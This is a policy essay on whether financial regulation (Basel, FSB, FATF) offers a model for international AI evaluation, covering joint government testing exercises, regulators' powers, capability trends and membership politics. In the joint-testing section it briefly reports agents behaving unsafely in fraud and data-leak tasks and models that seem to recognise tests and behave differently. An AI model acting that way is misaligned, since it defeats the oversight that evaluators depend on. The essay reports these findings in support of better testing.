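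Listing does seem to cost countries money. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, covers 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. It uses machine learning to choose which other influences on capital flows to control for, such as interest rates and economic growth, and estimates that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP. A fall of that size lasting one quarter would equal about 1.9% of a year's output. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other inflows such as bank loans all declined.

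Some earlier studies had found little or no effect, although one had found a large fall in flows into banks. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) puts the fall in inflows at 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, lower than the IMF paper's figure. It tries to separate the effect of the formal listing from what banks and investors had already done during the evaluation, which probably explains part of the difference. It also finds that only 40–70% of the effect reversed when a country came off the list, perhaps because foreign banks that have cut ties are slow to restore them. The direction of the effect is now fairly well established, but its size is still uncertain.

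Neither estimate shows that listing reduces money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui state that their results concern financial pressure, not crime. They also found that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies, so their results provide little evidence of what a listing would do to the United States or China, where most leading AI developers are based. FATF's fifth round of evaluations, which began in late 2025 and will run for nearly six years, may be a better test of its influence on real enforcement because it gives more weight to effectiveness.

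FATF also gets help from banks, and an AI organization would have no equivalent at the start. Banks can face heavy fines for handling criminals' money, so many check or avoid customers in listed countries without waiting for a government to restrict trade. An importer of office software has no similar reason to ask where the AI inside it came from. IAIO members would have to pass laws giving importers that reason and then trace AI through long supply chains, and Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Restricting chips would be easier, because two countries cannot use the same chip at once and customs officers can at least look for it.

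### A stability board for technology

The best-known proposal modeled on the FSB appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2023. In *The AI Power Paradox*, Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, called for an international scientific body to advise governments, an effort by the United States and China to prevent an AI arms race, and a Geotechnology Stability Board to deal with AI-related crises. They compared the board to the FSB and other institutions that look for threats to the whole financial system, and called this approach "technoprudential."

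The board would work with national regulators and international standard setters to spot dangers early and keep a crisis in one country from spreading. It would also deal directly with the largest technology companies, which the proposal compares to systemically important banks. This goes beyond the FSB's role, because the FSB publishes a list of these banks but leaves national supervisors to oversee them. Direct contact with a handful of AI companies could help the board learn of a problem sooner, but the board would depend heavily on the companies' goodwill unless national regulators had the power to demand the same information.

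The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, of which Bremmer was a member, took up the idea in its interim report of December 2023, suggesting that a "techno-prudential" model might help protect global stability. Its final report in September 2024 made seven recommendations, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and an exchange for AI standards, but did not recommend a stability board. It left the question of a stronger institution, with powers to monitor and enforce, to be considered if the risks became more serious.

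Pablo Hernández de Cos argues more broadly that AI governance can learn from financial regulation. He chaired the Basel Committee from 2019 to 2024 and became head of the Bank for International Settlements in 2025, so he knows more than the other proposers about how bank supervisors reach agreement, but he also has a stake in their reputation. Microsoft's volume *Global Governance: Goals and Lessons for AI* (2024) also includes a chapter on finance, along with chapters on aviation, nuclear energy, climate science and particle physics. His argument and the volume are more useful for drawing lessons than for designing a new body.

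The FSB has also worked on AI, but its June 2026 sound practices cover financial firms' use of AI and do not address the testing of advanced models.

### Three designs

These proposals use finance in three different ways, and each would give AI evaluations a different job.

| Design | Closest financial model | AI proposal | Pressure on countries | Use of AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standards with peer review | Basel Committee, with the FSB's peer reviews | Lighter versions of the Advanced AI Governance Organization | Published findings and the opinion of other governments | A common method that countries apply and check one another on |
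| A board that watches for systemic risk | FSB | Geotechnology Stability Board | Warnings and coordinated action by national authorities | Early signs of danger across companies and countries |
| Certification backed by market access | FATF | International AI Organization | Loss of trade in AI products and chips | A license requirement that a country must enforce to keep its certificate |

The designs can overlap. The Advanced AI Governance Organization would move from peer review toward certification if its members attached trade penalties to its standards, and a stability board could use test results that other bodies collected. Hernández de Cos's argument fits most naturally with shared standards, since the committee he chaired works through them.

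The proposals differ most in how good the evaluations have to be. A stability board can act on a rough warning and ask for more information, because a false alarm does it little harm beyond lost time and some credibility. Peer review needs tests that officials in different countries can run in the same way, or they will argue about methods instead of results. Certification needs the most reliable tests, since a country could lose access to chips and foreign customers if its regulator accepted results that the IAIO did not trust.

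## Whether the financial model fits AI evaluation

Bank supervisors already had most of what they needed when they began to cooperate. The argument for copying their arrangements assumes that AI regulators have it too, or soon could. It has five premises:

1. Evaluators in different countries can produce comparable results.
2. National supervisors exist that can demand tests and act on the findings.
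3. Standards can keep pace with the technology.
4. Companies can disclose enough for outsiders to check the results.
5. The countries with the leading AI companies will join.

Banking never met all five in full, so the fair comparison is with what was good enough for Basel.

### Comparable results

The capital ratio puts every bank on one scale, but a bank's position on it depends partly on who does the calculation. In an exercise reported in the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), 32 large international banks used their own models to estimate the risk of the same borrowers. They ranked the borrowers in much the same order but disagreed about how likely each was to default and how much a lender would then lose. These differences could have moved some outliers' capital ratios from a benchmark of 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%,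 though most banks fell within a narrower range. The banks agreed most about companies and least about governments, perhaps because governments default too rarely to provide much data. In 2017 the Committee wrote of a "worrying degree of variability" in risk weights at the peak of the financial crisis, as quoted on the legal information site Better Regulation, and its output floor was partly a response to this variability.

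The closest thing in AI to the 2013 exercise is a series of joint tests by government testing bodies. Their network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

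In a 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same public tests on Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math, correct answers | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension, score out of 100 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

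In math, all three used the same general method, and they couldn't explain the gap until they shared their code. It came from differences in the limit on answer length and in the software that extracted the final number. In reading, the Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent more time refining their instructions. Neither approach was a mistake. The American score was closer to the best the model could do, while the other two were closer to what a casual user might get.

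The next exercise, in February 2025, covered Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts that tested whether the models would help with crimes, invade privacy, infringe copyright or let users bypass their safeguards. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that human reviewers found 85% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 74% of the other's. A third model graded the same answers and disagreed with the reviewers in 19% of cases in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. It often passed answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. Local law also mattered, as Canada's reviewers pointed out that one copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since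 2016.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a third exercise, which tested agents, AI systems that plan and use software tools to carry out tasks. Two models each attempted 156 tasks per language in nine languages. The tasks involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information. On average, the larger model behaved safely in about 46% of cases and the smaller one in 23%. The two models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The reviewers did not always agree with one another either, and had to debate, for example, whether an agent may send a doctor someone's personal data without removing the name.

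In another part of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU ran two models on hacking puzzles. The choice of puzzle set affected the success rate more than the choice of model or any setting. The models also ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, so the scores may understate their abilities. A model may also recognize a test and behave differently than it would in real use. Agents in the fraud and leakage tests showed signs of this at least seven times in English alone.

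These tests do not produce anything like a capital ratio. A bank's capital and its losses are both sums of money, so the ratio gives at least a rough idea of how large a loss the bank could survive. A score of 40% on one set of hacking puzzles cannot be converted into a score on another set, and neither score shows how much damage the model could do.

Basel also started with a crude measure. Its first risk weights were round numbers that officials had negotiated, and the Committee spent decades correcting them. The AI institutes closed the gap between their math results within weeks by comparing code. As with the banks in 2013, their scores varied widely but the ranking was consistent, with the larger agent rated safer than the smaller one in every language.

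The network's first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), builds on this experience. It calls for evaluators to grade answers the same way every time, but lets them adapt their prompts to each model when they want to measure the limit of its abilities. The guidance mainly covers automatically graded tests of ability. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave, which are probably the most important tests for dangerous systems.

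The institutes can therefore already agree on how to run a given test, but not on which result makes a model too dangerous to release. That is enough agreement to begin peer review, but a poor basis for certification decisions that could cut off a country's access to chips.

### Supervisors with legal powers

The Basel Committee brought together authorities that could already give banks orders. Most government bodies that test AI cannot give orders to anyone.

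The main exception is the European Commission's AI Office, whose enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask the company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The evaluations may include access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* So far the Office prefers persuasion, and the Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first choice.

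The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the government's technology department and has no statutory power to inspect a company. It tests leading models before release with the developers' permission. A law could give it the power to inspect, but Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first.

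The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, also relies on agreements. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test models before release, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their earlier deals. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). A bill in Congress would raise its funding to $20 million, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* doubts that money alone would give it enough authority.

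| | EU AI Office | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Can require it by law | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers |
| After a worrying result | Can order changes, seek a withdrawal and impose fines | Can advise the developer and ministers | Can advise the developer and other agencies |

In banking, the home country's supervisor has the main responsibility for a bank and the fullest access to it. The position in AI is nearly the reverse. Most of the leading AI companies outside China are American, but the US evaluator depends on their consent, while the EU, where they are foreign firms, has the legal powers.

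Other countries would not fill the gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of the EU and 19 countries that have no frontier AI developer. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings.

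Governments can create such powers. Congress did not tell American bank regulators to set minimum capital levels until 1983, five years before the Basel accord. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close the gaps in their own laws without waiting for an international agreement on which AI capabilities to ban. The testing bodies also have skilled staff, and hiring them may be harder than passing a short bill. This is a fairly good reply for countries that want to regulate, but until the United States gives CAISI or another agency legal powers, American companies could stop cooperating with a standard as soon as it became expensive.

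### Keeping pace

Banks had more than four years to meet the first Basel standard, and a company loan in 1992 was much like one in 1988. AI changes faster. METR, an independent evaluator, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that time horizons on its mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

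At that rate a four-year phase-in would span about 13 doublings:

48 months ÷ 3.6 months ≈ 13.3

Thirteen doublings would multiply the starting figure of 27 hours by about 8,000, to roughly a century of full-time work. This is not a forecast, since the trend could slow or the measure could stop meaning much long before then. But even a rate three times slower would give more than four doublings, enough to make a list of dangerous capabilities from the first year outdated by the last.

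Other standard setters are no quicker. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission typically revise a standard every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). The testing network took 20 months to produce its first joint guidance. The institutes acknowledged that two of the three tests in their 2024 pilot were probably already too easy to distinguish between strong models.

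One answer is to keep the procedure fixed and have a technical committee update the tests and danger thresholds every few months. The Basel Committee already has a faster track for technical amendments. The procedure could require a regulator to test each new model before release, make a serious effort to draw out its full abilities, have a second team repeat the most important tests, and retire any test that most leading models pass. These requirements don't become outdated when models improve.

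Domestic law would have to allow this. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As developers learn to get the same ability from less computing, a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models it was meant to cover. A statute that refers to a regularly updated list would stay current longer, although some legislatures would object to giving that much power to a committee abroad.

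Thresholds are the harder problem because they carry the largest financial stakes. Similar questions deadlocked the Basel talks in the 1980s, and an AI committee that met every quarter to decide which models were too dangerous to sell would face the same dispute at each meeting. The committee could probably update its procedures quickly enough. It could do the same for thresholds if members agreed in advance to accept the experts' figure unless most of them objected. The Basel Committee has never had such a rule.

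### Secrets

Bank supervisors routinely handle confidential information, but a rival would not learn how to build a better bank from a loan book. AI developers might learn how to build a better system from the details of a rival's advanced one.

Anthropic limited what METR could publish about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR used the company's internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

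The company's reason is serious, since a safety assessment that sped up the race would partly defeat its purpose. But readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which is a good argument for letting outsiders see the data instead of relying on a company's summary.

The testing network's exercises have largely avoided the problem. They mostly used models that anyone can download, and the later reports omit which model earned which score. The American and British institutes went further in late 2024, when they published joint tests of two models they had examined before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But the two governments are close allies, and both companies had agreed to the tests.

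The firewall that Trager and colleagues proposed would leave companies' secrets with domestic regulators, much as Basel reviewers leave inspecting banks to the home supervisor. To check on those regulators, an international AI body could adapt the 2013 exercise. Every regulator would test the same downloadable model, and reviewers would compare the scores, as the three institutes did in their pilot. A regulator with a very different result would have to explain it, and no company's secrets would leave the country.

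That would show whether a regulator was competent, but not whether it was honest about its own country's companies. Before 2008, Irish supervisors lacked the will to act more than they lacked information, and a government that sees AI as a matter of national power has more reason to be lenient than Ireland had. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) discusses Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. The study found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Allies could probably manage a firewall of this kind, but one between the United States and China would leave the most important claims unchecked.

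### Who would join

China has belonged to the Basel Committee and the FSB since 2009, but it is not a member of the AI testing network. In July 2026 it founded its own body in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with 29 member countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). A month later it had 38 members, and the US government was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

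The United States gives the testing network limited support. It helped lead the 2024 pilot but did not help conduct the two larger exercises. It hosted the network's December 2025 meeting in San Diego, after which the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and Britain became coordinator. NIST (2026), the agency that houses CAISI, said CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

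On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to support outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

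On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact," which Britain will pursue as president of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, November 2026). The G20 is a promising place to try because both the United States and China belong to it and it has already created the FSB. But it created the FSB during a financial crisis that had badly hurt most of its members, and the compact is so far only a proposal.

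A government that wants to start sooner could form a small group with like-minded countries. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares such a group with two alternatives. The like-minded countries would move fastest and have plenty of expertise, but their standards would have the least legitimacy elsewhere. A global body would be slower and have less expertise, but its standards would have more legitimacy. A group built around the United States and China would have high expertise, with middling speed and legitimacy. The paper proposes that the like-minded countries work on safety thresholds, the group with China on plans for responding to incidents, and the global body on shared technical methods.

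Clubs can also leave other countries with little say. In the ten-language exercise, Kenya reviewed the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but did not choose the models or define the measures, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Kenya had a larger role in the agent exercise, for which it wrote ten fraud tasks. Hatz describes a stronger warning from 1946, when the United States proposed to put dangerous nuclear work under international control and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

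The 1988 accord supports starting with a small group of countries, since two countries pressed the others to agree and most of the world followed. But no rival financial center then offered banks an alternative to New York and London. China has its own leading AI developers and an organization that other countries can join. Excluding China would put much less pressure on it than the threat of exclusion put on Japan, and might lead more countries to join the rival organization.

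A small group of countries still seems the better starting point for developing test methods, because its members already work together and can correct their mistakes quickly. The group would have to publish its methods and admit any country that could reproduce its results. The United States and China, however, could exchange incident alerts without agreeing on test scores, and each would want early warning of a dangerous failure in the other's systems.
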